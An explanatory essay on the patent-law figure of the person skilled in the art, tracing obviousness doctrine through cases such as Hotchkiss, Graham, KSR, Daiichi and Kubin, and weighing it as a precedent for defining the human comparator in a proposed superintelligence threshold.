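# Patent law's person skilled in the art as a precedent for a moving human comparator in superintelligence law

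## What is the skilled person in patent law, and why compare it with a superintelligence threshold?

The skilled person is an imaginary ordinary worker in a technical field whom patent examiners and judges use to decide whether an invention deserves a patent. An invention that would have been obvious to this person gets no patent, even if it is new. American lawyers call the figure the "person having ordinary skill in the art", or PHOSITA, where "art" is an old word for a technical field. A comparator is any person or group whose performance a legal test uses as its measure. The skilled person is a moving comparator because its abilities are supposed to rise as real workers learn more and get better tools.

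Proposed bans on superintelligence also compare a machine with people, whose abilities are changing as they work with AI. Patent lawyers have dealt with a changing human standard for more than 150 years.

### Patents and obviousness

The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) describes a patent as a right to stop others from making, using, selling or importing an invention, generally for up to 20 years from the date of the application. The usual justification is economic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Patent Law* (2020), without patents anyone could copy an invention freely, so there would be little incentive to create one. In return for the patent, the inventor must publish enough detail for others to make and use the invention after the patent ends.

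Novelty is an easy requirement to meet. Meara (2002), in *Just Who Is the Person Having Ordinary Skill in the Art?*, gives the example of an orange plastic trash bag, which is new if all earlier bags were black, brown or green. Few people would want to give its maker a monopoly. A purple sunscreen would likewise be new if all earlier sunscreens were white. It may well be obvious if the colour is only decoration, but it may deserve a patent if the purple compound blocks ultraviolet light better than anything before it. The answer depends on what an ordinary formulator of sunscreens would have known and tried.

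The American rule is in section 103 of title 35 of the U.S. Code, *Conditions for patentability; non-obvious subject matter*. Prior art is the public knowledge that existed before the relevant date. An inventor cannot get a patent if, despite its differences from the prior art, the invention as a whole would have been obvious before the filing date to a person with ordinary skill in the field. European lawyers call this defect a lack of inventive step. Under section 103, it doesn't matter whether the inventor arrived at the invention through years of tedious work or a sudden insight.

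Congress put this test into the patent statute only in 1952. The notes printed with the section trace the practice back to at least 1850, and lawyers usually cite *Hotchkiss et al. v. Greenwood et al*, an 1851 U.S. Supreme Court case about doorknobs, as its origin. John Hotchkiss and two partners held an 1841 patent on knobs made of potter's clay or porcelain, and they sued a rival firm. Clay knobs already existed, and so did the fastening, a metal shank held in a dovetailed cavity. Only the use of that fastening with a clay knob was new. The Court ruled against the partners, holding that there was no invention unless the work took more ingenuity than "an ordinary mechanic acquainted with the business" had.

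The majority accepted that the clay knob might be better and cheaper than a metal or wooden one. Justice Woodbury, who dissented, would have protected anything new that was better and cheaper than its predecessors, regardless of the skill it took to make. His test required no imaginary person because it compared products only with other products. Congress later codified the majority's approach, which compared the product with what a worker could have done.

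A century later, the U.S. Supreme Court explained the purpose of the comparison in *Graham et al. v. John Deere Co. of Kansas City et al* (1966), a dispute over a spring clamp for plows. The task, it said, was to find a way to pick out the inventions that nobody would devise or disclose without the incentive of a patent. If competent workers would have made an improvement anyway, the public gains nothing by granting a monopoly on it.

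### Who applies the test

*Graham* also set the method for deciding whether an invention was obvious. The decision-maker first determines what the prior art contains, how the invention differs from it, and the level of ordinary skill in the field, meaning the skilled person's education, experience and abilities. Commercial success, or others' earlier failure to solve the problem, can serve as supporting evidence.

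A patent examiner is the first to assess obviousness. Under the USPTO's *Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103* (2024), the examiner finds the facts on those three inquiries, and obviousness is a legal conclusion based on those facts. An applicant can contest a rejection or narrow the claims.

A competitor can challenge a granted patent before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal that Congress created inside the patent office in 2011, as Zirpoli and Hickey (2024) explain in *The Patent Trial and Appeal Board and Inter Partes Review*. Validity can also come up in a federal trial court, typically when the owner sues for infringement and the defendant replies that the patent is invalid. The court presumes that the patent is valid, so the challenger must prove otherwise with clear and convincing evidence. A jury may settle disputed facts, though validity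 is ultimately a question of law. Appeals from the board and the trial courts go to the Federal Circuit, which Congress set up in 1982 to make patent law more uniform. Eisenberg (2019) observed that it reverses both at essentially the same rate. The Supreme Court very occasionally takes a case.

Meara cites figures showing that, from 1989 to 1996, litigants raised obviousness more often than any other ground of invalidity, and that 42% of the patents invalidated in litigation were invalidated for obviousness.

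In one dispute, a patent examiner and three courts each had to judge what the skilled person would have found obvious. Teleflex, a maker of car parts, held the rights to a patent on an adjustable accelerator pedal with an electronic sensor mounted at a fixed pivot. The examiner had rejected a broader version as an obvious combination of two earlier patents, then allowed the narrower one without seeing an earlier adjustable pedal that already had a fixed pivot. Teleflex sued a rival, KSR. The trial judge defined the skilled person as someone with a degree in mechanical engineering, or equivalent industry experience, who was familiar with pedal control systems, and ruled that this engineer would have found the invention obvious. The Federal Circuit reversed because the judge had not identified specifically enough what would have prompted the engineer to put the sensor there. The U.S. Supreme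 Court unanimously reversed the Federal Circuit in *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc. et al* (2007).

The judges could share a description of the skilled person and still disagree about what that person would have thought of doing. The engineer's qualifications were hardly at issue. The case suggests that defining the comparator in a legal threshold may not be enough to settle how the threshold applies.

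### A fiction with unusual abilities

Judges acknowledge that the skilled person is imaginary. A 1987 Federal Circuit opinion, which Meara quotes, called the figure a "ghost", like the "reasonable man" and other ghosts in the law. The reasonable person comes from tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as careless injury. To decide whether a driver was negligent, a jury asks what a reasonable person would have done. In *Graham*, the Supreme Court expected obviousness to be about as hard to judge as negligence, and thought courts could likewise develop the test case by case.

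Courts have mostly defined the skilled person by exclusion. *The Ghost in the Patent System* (Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen, 2022) traces the main statements. In 1983 the Federal Circuit said that the skilled person is not the judge, a layman, an expert in a remote field, or a genius in the field at hand. In 1985 the court also excluded the inventor, saying that inventors as a class have something that sets them apart from workers of ordinary skill, but it declined to say what. The skilled person thinks along conventional lines and, since *KSR*, also has ordinary creativity, a limited ability to combine and adapt known things.

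This ordinary worker has superhuman knowledge, though, because courts presume that the skilled person knows all the relevant prior art, however obscure and in whatever language. Relevant prior art includes work in the inventor's own field and anything reasonably pertinent to the problem. It even includes some patent applications that were still secret at the time, since the office publishes applications only 18 months after filing. A 1966 opinion described the inventor in a workshop with every relevant document hanging on the walls. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen call the skilled person "somewhat of a plodder", with little creativity and an enormous store of facts, and doubt that this figure resembles the average inventor in any field.

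### Describing people or serving a policy

The odd mixture makes more sense given a decades-old argument among tort lawyers about whether a comparator describes how real people behave or whether courts build it to serve a policy.

A Wisconsin court took the descriptive view of the reasonable person in 1931, when it appealed to the judgment of "the great mass of mankind". Judge Learned Hand took the policy-driven view in 1947 and put it as a formula. A person is negligent if they skip a precaution when

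B < P × L,

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the size of the loss. The policy here is efficiency. Suppose most drivers on a certain road speed. On the descriptive view the reasonable driver may speed too, while Hand's driver slows down whenever slowing down costs less than the crashes it would prevent. Hand still needs facts, because someone has to estimate P and L, but the policy determines which facts are worth collecting. Some courts sit in between and ask what the community feels people ought to do, which is often but not always what they do.

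The skilled person is partly a description of real people and partly an idealization. Courts look at the education of active workers in a field, but they also presume perfect knowledge, which nobody has. Observation alone also cannot separate the skilled person from the inventor. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen point out that most workers in biotechnology hold doctorates and could in principle invent something. They found no decision in which a court asks whether the skilled person ought to be a real or an idealized figure.

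Scholars disagree about the remedy. Daralyn Durie and Mark Lemley argued, after *KSR*, for a realistic skilled person, who knows and does what scientists in the field really would, with the same gaps in their knowledge. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen want courts to start from the purpose of each rule, because facts about workers are of little use until a court knows what it needs them for. They conclude that the aims of the obviousness rule do not support the presumption of perfect knowledge. The presumption might push inventors to search more widely, and it spares courts an argument over whether a worker would have come across a particular document, but the judges who created it did not defend it on such grounds. The skilled person's limited creativity is easier to defend, because it arguably helps to identify what people would invent in a world with market rewards and no patents, which is close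 to the purpose that the Supreme Court stated in *Graham*.

### The problem for a superintelligence law

People who want to ban superintelligence generally define it as, roughly, an AI system that outperforms people by some margin across some range of tasks. The superintelligence threshold, the legal line above which a system would count as superintelligent, therefore needs a human comparator. Someone has to decide which people to compare the system with, at what date and with what tools.

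If the comparator for a superintelligence threshold is an engineer with an AI assistant, the threshold rises whenever the assistant improves, and a system above the threshold one year could be below it the next without changing. If the comparator is the same engineer with pencil and paper, the threshold stays roughly where it is, but it may cover software that people already use at work every day.

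The comparator in a superintelligence law could also be descriptive or policy-driven. A regulator with a descriptive comparator would find out what engineers can currently do with their assistants. Drafters of a policy-driven comparator would start with the harm they want to prevent. If they feared systems whose work no human could check, for example, they might give the comparator only the tools that human checkers actually have. The same system could exceed the threshold under one approach but not the other.

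Patent law offers useful experience because its comparator has had to cope with change on this scale. In *Graham*, the Supreme Court insisted that its standard had stayed the same while technology had advanced rapidly, and that anyone who wanted a patent had to take the advance into account. Burk and Lemley (2001), in *Is Patent Law Technology-Specific?*, argue that the skilled person lets one general set of rules adapt to new technologies, but they found the adaptation faulty. The Federal Circuit seemed to regard programmers as extremely skilled and biotechnologists as knowing very little, a picture that came from older cases and no longer matched either industry. Because judges follow precedent, they can keep using an outdated account of what a skilled person knows.

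No published proposal appears to use the skilled person, or anything modelled on it, to define superintelligence. The comparison is an argument by analogy, and no legislature or court has tried it out.

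## How does a court decide who the skilled person is?

A court constructs the skilled person by choosing a technical field, setting the level of ordinary skill in it, and asking what someone with that skill would have done with the prior art. Traficonte and Armstrong (2024), in *People Having Ordinary Skills in the Arts*, find that American judges now focus on the person's field, skill and creativity. Ni (2026), in *The Struggling Hypothetical*, examines drug patents in the same order.

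The level of ordinary skill is one of the three inquiries that the U.S. Supreme Court set in *Graham*, alongside the content of the prior art and the invention's differences from it. Graham's new plow clamp held the plow's shank below a hinge plate instead of above it, and the patent's owners argued that this let the shank flex along its whole length when the plow hit a rock. The Court replied that anyone who wanted more flex could get it by not boxing the shank in, and held the patent invalid. This reasoning did not depend on the skilled person's training. Traficonte and Armstrong point out that the Court made the level of skill a key step but gave no instructions for working it out, so the lower courts had to develop their own.

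### Choosing the field

The field determines whose skill the court measures and which documents that person would have consulted. The Federal Circuit's *In Re Gpac Inc* (1995) concerned a system for containing dust while workers removed asbestos from a building. Contractors used to seal the room, but the seals leaked and the workers breathed heavily contaminated air. The inventor, Anthony Natale, instead drew a steady stream of air in through a large inlet and out through filters, so that low pressure held the dust inside. A flap closed the inlet if the pressure failed. The patent office rejected Natale's claims by combining a reference book on asbestos with twelve older patents, none of which dealt with asbestos removal. Seven were for ventilation dampers and three were for tent flaps.

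The court agreed with the patent owner that the twelve patents came from an entirely different field. It counted them as prior art anyway because each dealt with a problem Natale faced. A tent maker cuts a flap slightly larger than the opening so that it overlaps the edges and seals, and Natale's inlet flap worked the same way. The skilled person in this case therefore worked in asbestos removal but knew the patents on camping tents.

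The European Patent Office (EPO) chooses the skilled person's field based on the technical problem. According to the EPO's *Definition of the skilled person*, a digest of decisions by its boards of appeal, a board states the problem without giving away the solution, and the skilled person is whoever is qualified to solve it. If the inventor found the answer in another field, a specialist in that field doesn't count unless the prior art pointed there. In one case, an opponent attacked a patent on motor vehicles by starting from a document about tumble dryers. The board reasoned that if the skilled person was a vehicle engineer, they would never have consulted the document, and if they were an appliance engineer, they would not have found the solution obvious. The boards still disagree about whether the skilled person has any role before someone has stated the problem, according to the EPO's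 *Skilled person*.

Courts can pick a field because a patent has a definite subject. A general-purpose AI system doesn't have one, so the drafters of a superintelligence threshold would themselves have to name the fields or the people.

### Setting the level of skill

In the Federal Circuit's *Environmental Designs, Ltd. v. Union Oil Company of California* (1983), the judges listed six factors that may help to set the level of ordinary skill:

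- the inventor's education
- the type of problems that people in the field encounter
- earlier solutions to those problems
- the speed of innovation
- the sophistication of the technology
- the education of active workers in the field

The list in *GPAC* is the same but omits the inventor's education. Both opinions leave the factors unweighted and allow one to predominate, and courts rarely work through them all.

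Only the factors on education describe people directly. The others describe the work, so a court has to infer what sort of person could do it. In *GPAC* these two kinds of evidence conflicted. The patent's owner offered expert evidence that people in asbestos removal had hands-on experience and little formal engineering education. The Federal Circuit gave more weight to the reference book and the nature of the job. It reasoned that the work demanded technical sophistication and professional skill because the dust was so dangerous and hard to contain and the trade was so heavily regulated. The court's skilled person was more accomplished than the workers the experts described, although neither the court nor the patent office stated a specific level.

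A court that does state a level of skill usually names a degree and a number of years. Traficonte and Armstrong collect many examples. In a 2019 case about electrosurgical devices, the skilled person had the equivalent of a bachelor's degree in engineering, gained through education or practical experience, plus at least two or three years of developing or using such devices. In a 2015 drug case, the court let more experience make up for less education. The person could have an advanced degree and two years of practical experience, a master's degree and four years, or a bachelor's degree and six. Some definitions require no degree. In a 2016 case about pitching machines, the skilled person knew basic engineering principles and dealt with suppliers of motor controls while designing and making the machines.

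A court can easily check a degree or length of service, but neither shows what a person can do. That is a serious limitation for a superintelligence threshold, which compares performance.

### Evidence and incentives

In *Environmental Designs*, the trial judge never specified a level of skill. The Federal Circuit saw no need for one because both sides agreed that their chemical experts, who had extensive backgrounds in sulfur chemistry, were people of ordinary skill. The patent covered a process for removing the last 3% of the sulfur from an industrial gas stream by first converting several sulfur compounds into hydrogen sulfide. Before they learned of the process, both experts had believed that this conversion would not adequately solve the problem. The court used these two real people in place of the fictional skilled person and treated their disbelief as strong evidence that the invention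 was not obvious.

Parties more often disagree, and each calls an expert to testify from the skilled person's perspective. The definition then affects who may testify, because a witness must have at least as much skill as the skilled person. *Person Having Ordinary Skill In The Art ("PHOSITA")*, the law firm Klarquist's digest of Federal Circuit rulings, includes the 2022 *Kyocera* case, in which the court excluded an expert who lacked the design experience that the parties' definition required.

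*Best Medical*, another 2022 case in the digest, concerned an invention that ran on a computer. The patent board decided that the skilled person needed formal programming experience, which the inventors had. It then discounted the evidence of the patent owner's expert, who had none, and found the invention obvious.

The patent's text is also evidence of the skill level. If the inventors don't explain how to do a step, a court may treat that as an admission that skilled people already knew how. In a 2020 case about a class of boron compounds called organoborons, the inventors' only guidance on turning them into a medicine was to cite well-known manuals. The court inferred that the inventors "did not consider formulating organoborons a great challenge", as quoted in the Klarquist digest. The USPTO also lets examiners use their own technical expertise to describe the skilled person. A court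 doesn't need to make a finding on skill if the prior art itself reflects the level and nobody has shown a need for testimony.

Each side argues for a skilled person who suits its case. A company accused of infringement wants the invention to look obvious, so it proposes a highly trained and creative specialist in the exact field, as Traficonte and Armstrong explain. The patent owner proposes a generalist who is as close to a layperson as possible.

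A patent owner also has a reason not to argue for too low a level of skill. The patent must teach a skilled person how to make and use the invention, and a less skilled person needs more teaching. The EPO's *Person skilled in the art*, part of its examination guidelines, applies the same level of skill to this requirement and to obviousness. American scholars disagree about whether the two levels should match.

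### The ear-drop case

The Federal Circuit's *Daiichi Sankyo v Apotex* (2007) shows how much can depend on whether the skilled person is a generalist or a specialist. Daiichi owned a patent, filed in 1988, on treating ear infections by putting the antibiotic ofloxacin directly into the ear. Apotex wanted to sell a generic version and argued that the treatment had been obvious.

At trial, Daiichi proposed a general practitioner or pediatrician of modest experience as the skilled person. Apotex proposed a physician with a detailed understanding of ear diseases who was also a pharmaceutical scientist with a doctorate. The judge chose the general practitioner or pediatrician, who is often the first to treat an ear infection. The parties' briefs offered little argument on the point, so the judge looked to earlier cases about medical treatments. The only binding one concerned an osteoporosis drug,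 and the parties to that case had never disputed the level of skill.

The most important prior art was a 1986 article by a doctor named Ganz. Antibiotics applied in the ear could damage hearing, but Ganz reported no side effects from treating middle ear infections with drops of ciprofloxacin, which belongs to the same drug family as ofloxacin. Ganz also advised that only ear specialists should use drugs of this family, and only in difficult cases. Because specialists were outside the level of skill the trial judge had set, the judge dismissed the finding and upheld the patent. Daiichi's expert had similarly testified that the article contained nothing relevant because Ganz was writing for a completely different group of physicians.

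The Federal Circuit held that the trial judge had chosen the wrong practitioner. The inventors had developed the drops, which a family doctor could prescribe but would not know how to develop. One inventor was a professor of ear, nose and throat medicine, another managed clinical drug development at Daiichi, and the third researched antibiotics there. They had tested ofloxacin on guinea pigs, which family doctors do not normally do. The court therefore defined the skilled person as someone who develops drugs and treatments for the ear, or an ear specialist who also has training in drug formulation.

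Ganz's results would have strongly suggested the invention to this person. Apotex's expert testified that a skilled reader would expect a close relative of ciprofloxacin to work about equally well and would think it very likely to be safe. Daiichi's expert answered mainly that a family doctor would not learn this from the article. The expert also said, without giving support, that one antibiotic's safety cannot be inferred from another's. The court held the patent invalid.

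Both courts considered the same claim, article and filing date, but one court's skilled person could learn more from the article than the other's. The family doctor had access to the article too, since the law presumes that the skilled person knows all the relevant prior art.

One weakness of the decision is that the court relied on the inventors' credentials to set the level of ordinary skill, although it had said in 1985 that inventors as a class have something that ordinary workers lack. Traficonte and Armstrong consider the inventors' training the decisive factor. If they are right, a company that puts better-qualified people on a problem makes its own invention harder to patent. The court had other grounds, including the kind of problem the patent addressed and a 1987 Daiichi document stating that many ear specialists wanted an ofloxacin solution. But Dailey (2007), in *Daiichi Sankyo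 Co. v. Apotex, Inc. (Fed. Cir. 2007) (reissued as precedential)*, still thought that Federal Circuit case law gave little guidance on the skilled person's attributes.

### When the skilled person is a team

Three people with different specialties invented Daiichi's treatment, yet the court asked whether it would have been obvious to one person. Teams now do most inventing. Traficonte and Armstrong found that, of U.S. patents granted in 2022 with at least one citation, 75% had two or more inventors and 34% had at least four. American courts still imagine a single person in the overwhelming majority of cases, and the exceptions mostly involve medicines.

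Some courts define the skilled person as a member of a team, or as the team itself. In *Indivior* (2019), a case about a dissolving film for treating opioid addiction, the skilled person had a bachelor's degree in pharmaceutical science or a related field and belonged to a team with someone experienced in manufacturing films. The accused company argued that the team should have more combined years of experience, which the Federal Circuit dismissed as "nitpicking". In *Cephalon* (2020), a trial court defined the skilled person as a team of people with doctorates who could consult a physician experienced in treating the relevant cancer.

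In *McCoy* (2021), a case about separating oil from gas during drilling, the skilled person was an engineer with access to experts. The patent's owner objected that such access would turn an ordinary engineer into an expert. The Federal Circuit answered that the skilled person has to reflect practice in the field, and petroleum engineers routinely relied on experts. It added that access to experts might be inappropriate in a field where relying on them was not routine.

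Traficonte and Armstrong know of no American case whose result depended on whether the skilled person was an individual or a team. They think the distinction should matter, because a team with varied expertise can find something obvious that no member would find obvious alone. The gap between individuals and teams is also a problem for a superintelligence threshold, because an AI system could outperform any individual engineer and still fall short of a large engineering company.

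The outcome of one English case depended on who belonged to the team. Kluwer Patent Blog's *English Court of Appeal judgment in Schlumberger continues pro patentee trend* (2010) covers a patent dispute about using electromagnetic surveys to look for oil under the seabed. A team that included a specialist in these surveys would have thought the invention at least worth trying. The patent's owner conceded that a team would need such a specialist to carry out the invention after reading the patent. Lord Justice Jacob held that the team's membership could depend on the legal question, so the specialist could be included when the court asked whether the team could carry out the invention but left out when it asked whether the invention was obvious, and the patent survived. If the court had included the specialist from the start, it would have assumed that somebody had already thought of using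 the surveys, which was a large part of the inventors' contribution.

Parties can also change their minds about whether the skilled person is a team. In a 2016 case that EPLAW describes, the judge allowed each side one expert, in composite materials, based on what the parties said at an early hearing. Both sides later argued that the patent was addressed to a team. The judge held that they had been right the first time and that one skilled person was enough.

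### The European and English versions

American law has expressly credited the skilled person with ordinary creativity since *KSR*. European law credits this person with less. The EPO describes a practitioner of average knowledge and ability who can do the routine work and experiments normal in the field. In *T 0039/93 (Polymer powders)* (1996), an EPO Board of Appeal observed that no accepted definition gave the skilled person any inventive capability, and that this capability set the inventor apart. The Unified Patent Court, which hears patent cases for a group of European Union countries, takes a similar view. Managing IP's *Inventive step at the UPC* summarises the court's position: the skilled person has "no inventive skills and no imagination" and needs a pointer or motivation towards the invention, but will also take the next step as a matter of routine.

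In English law, Lord Reid described the skilled person as a technician who could absorb scores of patent documents but was "incapable of a scintilla of invention". Lord Justice Jacob quoted this in a 2004 judgment, *Rockwater v Coflexip*, an extract of which appears as Jacob (2009), *The skilled man*. Jacob concluded that the skilled person, if real, would be very boring, "a nerd", and that a skilled team would be an assembly of nerds. The skilled person forgets each document before reading the next, unless it is part of the field's background knowledge, one document refers clearly enough to the other, or combining them would take no invention. Jacob added that the skilled person is "not a complete android", because they share the prejudices and conservatism of the field.

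The description affected how parties argued about expert witnesses. IPKat's *A Nerd by Any Other Name* (2004) quotes Jacob's complaint that parties kept arguing, in effect, that "my witness is more nerdlike than his". In *Rockwater*, one barrister tried to discredit the other side's expert, a professor, by arguing that anyone with patents must be inventive. Jacob found this unhelpful. According to the judgment quoted in PatLit (2014), what matters is how well an expert explains things and the reasons behind the expert's opinion. Lord Justice Pill, who sat on the same case, objected to the word "nerd".

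In practice, the American and European versions may differ less than their wording suggests. The EPO digest includes a decision that the skilled person can be expected to look for solutions and make choices when design problems arise. In another, a board criticized an approach that seemed to deny that the skilled person could even draw conclusions from the prior art. Such a person could take some of the same steps as the American skilled person, who has ordinary creativity.

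Still, the difference in wording cannot come from observing engineers. Engineers in Munich and Detroit may have the same training, read the same journals and work for the same company, and their imagination does not depend on where the company files its application. Courts take some of the skilled person's traits from real workers, including background knowledge and, in England, prejudices, but the lack of inventiveness is a legal rule. One EPO board held that the skilled person in any field is a notional reference point and cannot be equated with any real person. Another defined the skilled person in genetic engineering as of 1978. According to the EPO, it concluded that this person was not a Nobel prize winner, even though some scientists in the field were.

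## How does the skilled person change over time?

The skilled person becomes more capable from one patent to the next but stays the same for any single patent. A court asks what an ordinary worker would have found obvious before the patent's date. If a company challenges a 2010 patent in 2026, the judge has to imagine a worker from 2010 without the papers, tools or habits that came later.

At the end of *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court describes how the standard moves. Once advances become shared knowledge, they "define a new threshold from which innovation starts once more", and the Court expects ordinary progress to begin from that higher level.

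### One date for each patent

Because the date is fixed, a later advance cannot count against an earlier invention. *KSR* discusses the battery in *United States v. Adams* (1966), which used water instead of the usual acid and had electrodes of magnesium and cuprous chloride. Earlier publications had warned that such electrodes were risky. The Court found the battery non-obvious because its parts worked together in an unexpected and fruitful way. The Court had to imagine an engineer who still took the warnings seriously, even though one who read about the battery afterwards would have had good reason to doubt them.

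In 2011, Congress changed the date used to judge whether an invention is obvious. Under the version of section 103 in *KSR*, the test was whether the invention would have been obvious "at the time the invention was made". The current version, which Ni quotes, uses the time "before the effective filing date". An application can sometimes take its effective filing date from an earlier application that it builds on. The change was part of a wider move from giving the patent to the first person to invent something to giving it to the first inventor to file. It covers applications with effective filing dates on or after March 16, 2013, so courts still use the old rule for older patents.

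The pedal patent in *KSR* shows the difference this can make. Its inventor, Steven Engelgau, swore that he invented the pedal on February 14, 1998, and he first applied for a patent on January 26, 1999. Suppose a trade magazine had described a similar pedal in June 1998. Under the old rule, Engelgau could have excluded the article by proving the February date. Under the current rule, the article would normally count, because the skilled person has another eleven months of knowledge. The filing date is also easier to prove, since it comes from patent office records rather than an inventor's notes or memory.

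The old rule could also produce two skilled persons for one patent. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen point out that courts tested obviousness as of the date of invention, but tested whether the patent taught enough as of the later filing date. The skilled person who read the patent to learn from it could therefore know about technology that the skilled person in the obviousness test did not.

### Three ways the level rises

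Each new relevant paper or patent adds to what the skilled person knows in every later case, so the level rises without anyone deciding that it should. Old prior art also continues to count. In the doorknob case, *Hotchkiss*, Justice Nelson of the U.S. Supreme Court recalled an earlier trial over a patent on wooden buttons faced with tin. The defendant produced a button from a coat worn before the American Revolution, made the same way but on a base of bone, and the patent's owner gave up the case.

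New tools raise the level of skill once they become routine. When that happens is harder to date than a publication, because a laboratory technique can spread for years before everyone in the field can use it reliably. The Federal Circuit's list of factors for setting the level of skill doesn't include tools, but Ni finds that examiners and judges have generally taken access to equipment into account. In *AliveCor v. Apple* (2025), the court accepted a skilled person with access to machine learning.

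Judges can also change the legal description of the skilled person, for example by saying that the person is more creative than earlier courts had assumed. They can do this even if real workers haven't changed. A new description can lower the level of skill as well as raise it. It also applies to patents already in force, whereas new documents and tools affect only later inventions.

### From the ordinary mechanic to ordinary creativity

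Later courts kept the "ordinary mechanic" of *Hotchkiss* and applied the standard to new industries. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen quote an 1883 decision that referred to a skilled mechanic "in the ordinary progress of manufactures", which implies that the standard moves. In 1910, Judge Learned Hand used a skilled mechanic in a case about the Wright brothers' aeroplane. He reasoned that a skilled operator who disliked the automatic link between two controls would simply disconnect it and attach the ropes to a lever or foot pedal.

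In 1941 the U.S. Supreme Court seemed to demand much more of inventors when it spoke of a "flash of creative genius". Congress rejected that demand in the 1952 Act, as Kwan (2010) explains in *A NAIL in the Coffin for Gene Patents*. The Act also replaced the mechanic with the "person having ordinary skill in the art". The new term suited chemists and engineers better, but Congress did not say how clever this person was.

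From 1961, the Federal Circuit's predecessor and then the Federal Circuit developed the "teaching, suggestion, or motivation" test, which made the skilled person rather unimaginative. Under this test, a combination of known parts was obvious only if the prior art, the nature of the problem or the skilled person's own knowledge gave a reason to combine them. The test was meant to guard against hindsight bias, the tendency to judge something more obvious once one knows it was done.

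*KSR* was a dispute about how strictly to apply this test. In the 1990s, carmakers were replacing the cable between the accelerator pedal and the engine with a computer, which needed an electronic sensor to read the pedal's position. Several earlier designs mattered:

- Asano's pedal could slide towards a short driver while one of its pivots stayed fixed, but it had no sensor.
- Rixon's adjustable pedal had a sensor in the footpad, where the moving wires chafed.
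- Smith's patent advised putting the sensor on a fixed part of the pedal assembly to protect the wires.
- Chevrolet sold trucks with separate sensors that a manufacturer could attach to an existing pedal.

Engelgau put the sensor at a fixed pivot. The Federal Circuit thought a designer would have had no reason to start with Asano's pedal, because Asano had been trying to keep the force needed to press the pedal constant, while Engelgau wanted something simpler, smaller and cheaper.

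The U.S. Supreme Court found this unrealistic. Carmakers were switching to electronic throttles, so a designer would have wanted to upgrade existing pedals, and the Asano pedal had an obvious place for the sensor. The Court reasoned that familiar things can have uses beyond their original purpose, and that an ordinary worker can often fit several patents together "like pieces of a puzzle". It concluded that the skilled person is "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton". It also held that a combination may be obvious because it was obvious to try, when there is a need to solve a problem, the known solutions are few and predictable, and trying them leads to the expected success.

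The Court kept the engineer's qualifications the same but treated the engineer as more creative. Because the invention still dated from February 1998, the April 2007 decision in effect changed the skilled person of 1998. This change may not have decided the case, though, since the trial judge had already found the pedal obvious under the old test.

### Two patent applications on genes

Two Federal Circuit cases about genes let us compare the effect of better tools with the effect of *KSR*. In both, scientists already knew of a protein, and the inventors claimed the DNA that encodes it.

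Knowing a protein does not tell a scientist the exact DNA sequence of its gene. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and DNA specifies each amino acid with a group of three chemical letters. There are 64 such groups but only 20 natural amino acids, so most amino acids have several possible spellings. Kwan gives the example of a short chain of seven leucines. Leucine has six spellings, so the number of DNA sequences that could encode the chain is

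6⁷ = 279,936.

More than 10³⁶ DNA sequences could encode one small protein of 79 amino acids. To find the one an animal uses, scientists cloned the gene. They made a "library" of DNA copies of the genes active in some tissue and searched it with a probe that would pick out the right copy.

According to the Board of Patent Appeals and Interferences' *Ex parte Thomas F. Deuel* (1993), Thomas Deuel and three colleagues filed a patent application on June 21, 1990, concerning a growth factor that makes cells divide and helps repair tissue. A European patent application had already disclosed the first 19 amino acids of what the patent office took to be the same protein, and a 1982 laboratory manual explained general methods for cloning genes. The board thought a skilled person would have wanted the protein's gene and would have had a reasonable expectation of finding it.

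The Federal Circuit's *In Re Thomas F. Deuel* (1995) reversed the board. The court held that the existence of a general cloning method was "essentially irrelevant" to whether the specific molecules were obvious. Nobody could have conceived of their exact sequences before isolating them, and the court held that what nobody could conceive of could not be obvious. But it suggested that if the full protein sequence had been known, a skilled person could perhaps have used a computer to list every DNA sequence that might encode it.

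Fourteen years later, the Federal Circuit's *In re Marek Z. Kubin and Raymond G. Goodwin* (2009) reached the opposite result and held the inventors' claim obvious. Kubin and Goodwin had claimed DNA for NAIL, a protein on the surface of the immune system's natural killer cells. Valiante's earlier patent described the same protein under another name, along with an antibody that recognized it and a five-step protocol for cloning its gene.

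| | *Deuel* (1995) | *Kubin* (2009) |
|---|---|---|
| Known about the protein | Its first 19 amino acids | Its existence and function, but no sequence |
| Available probe | None; the worker had to design one | An antibody specific to the protein |
| Cloning instructions | A general manual from 1982 | The manual's 1989 edition and a protocol for this protein |
| DNA claimed | Two exact molecules, and all DNA encoding the two proteins | DNA for the disclosed part of the protein and for variants at least 80% identical |
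| Result | Not obvious | Obvious |

### Better tools or different law?

The facts were worse for Kubin and Goodwin than for Deuel. Noonan (2007), who discussed the patent office's decision before the case reached the court, thought there were valid reasons to treat it differently from *Deuel*. One was the technique of expression cloning, in which scientists put the library's DNA into cells, let the cells make proteins, and use an antibody to find the cells that made the right one. They don't need to know any of the protein's sequence. Deuel had no specific antibody and could not have used this technique. This explains how Kubin and Goodwin could lose even though the prior art in their case contained no amino acid sequence.

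But some of the apparent improvement in technology is really an improvement in the prior art. Valiante's antibody and protocol were specific to this protein, so they would not have helped anyone clone Deuel's gene.

Under a strict reading of *Deuel*, Kubin and Goodwin would probably have won, because no document disclosed the DNA sequence and nobody could have pictured it in advance. In the earlier case of *Bell* (1993), the Federal Circuit had found genes non-obvious even though the prior art gave the protein's complete amino acid sequence and a general cloning method. JPO's *Trilateral Project 24.1-Biotechnology*, a page from the Japanese patent office's project with its American and European counterparts, says that *Bell* and *Deuel* did not set a general rule for DNA. On the patent offices' narrower reading, Valiante's detailed instructions might have been enough to make the gene obvious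 even without *KSR*.

Deuel's application could have failed under the 2009 approach. The board had found a reasonable expectation of success, which is all that obviousness requires under *Kubin*. But the court might have rejected that finding, because the 1982 manual did not explain how to choose a suitable library or design the probe. The European application also suggested that the protein was specific to the brain, but Deuel's team found their genes in libraries made from human placenta and cow uterus.

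The change in law seems to have mattered more. The patent office already considered cloning routine when it rejected Deuel's claims, as BioWorld reported at the time. The Federal Circuit ruled that the general method didn't matter, without saying that cloning was difficult. As long as that was the law, no general improvement in cloning could have made a specific gene obvious. In *Kubin* the court held that, after *KSR*, it could no longer treat the ease of cloning as irrelevant or "discount the significant abilities of artisans of ordinary skill". Valiante's instructions made the case easy once the court considered the tools.

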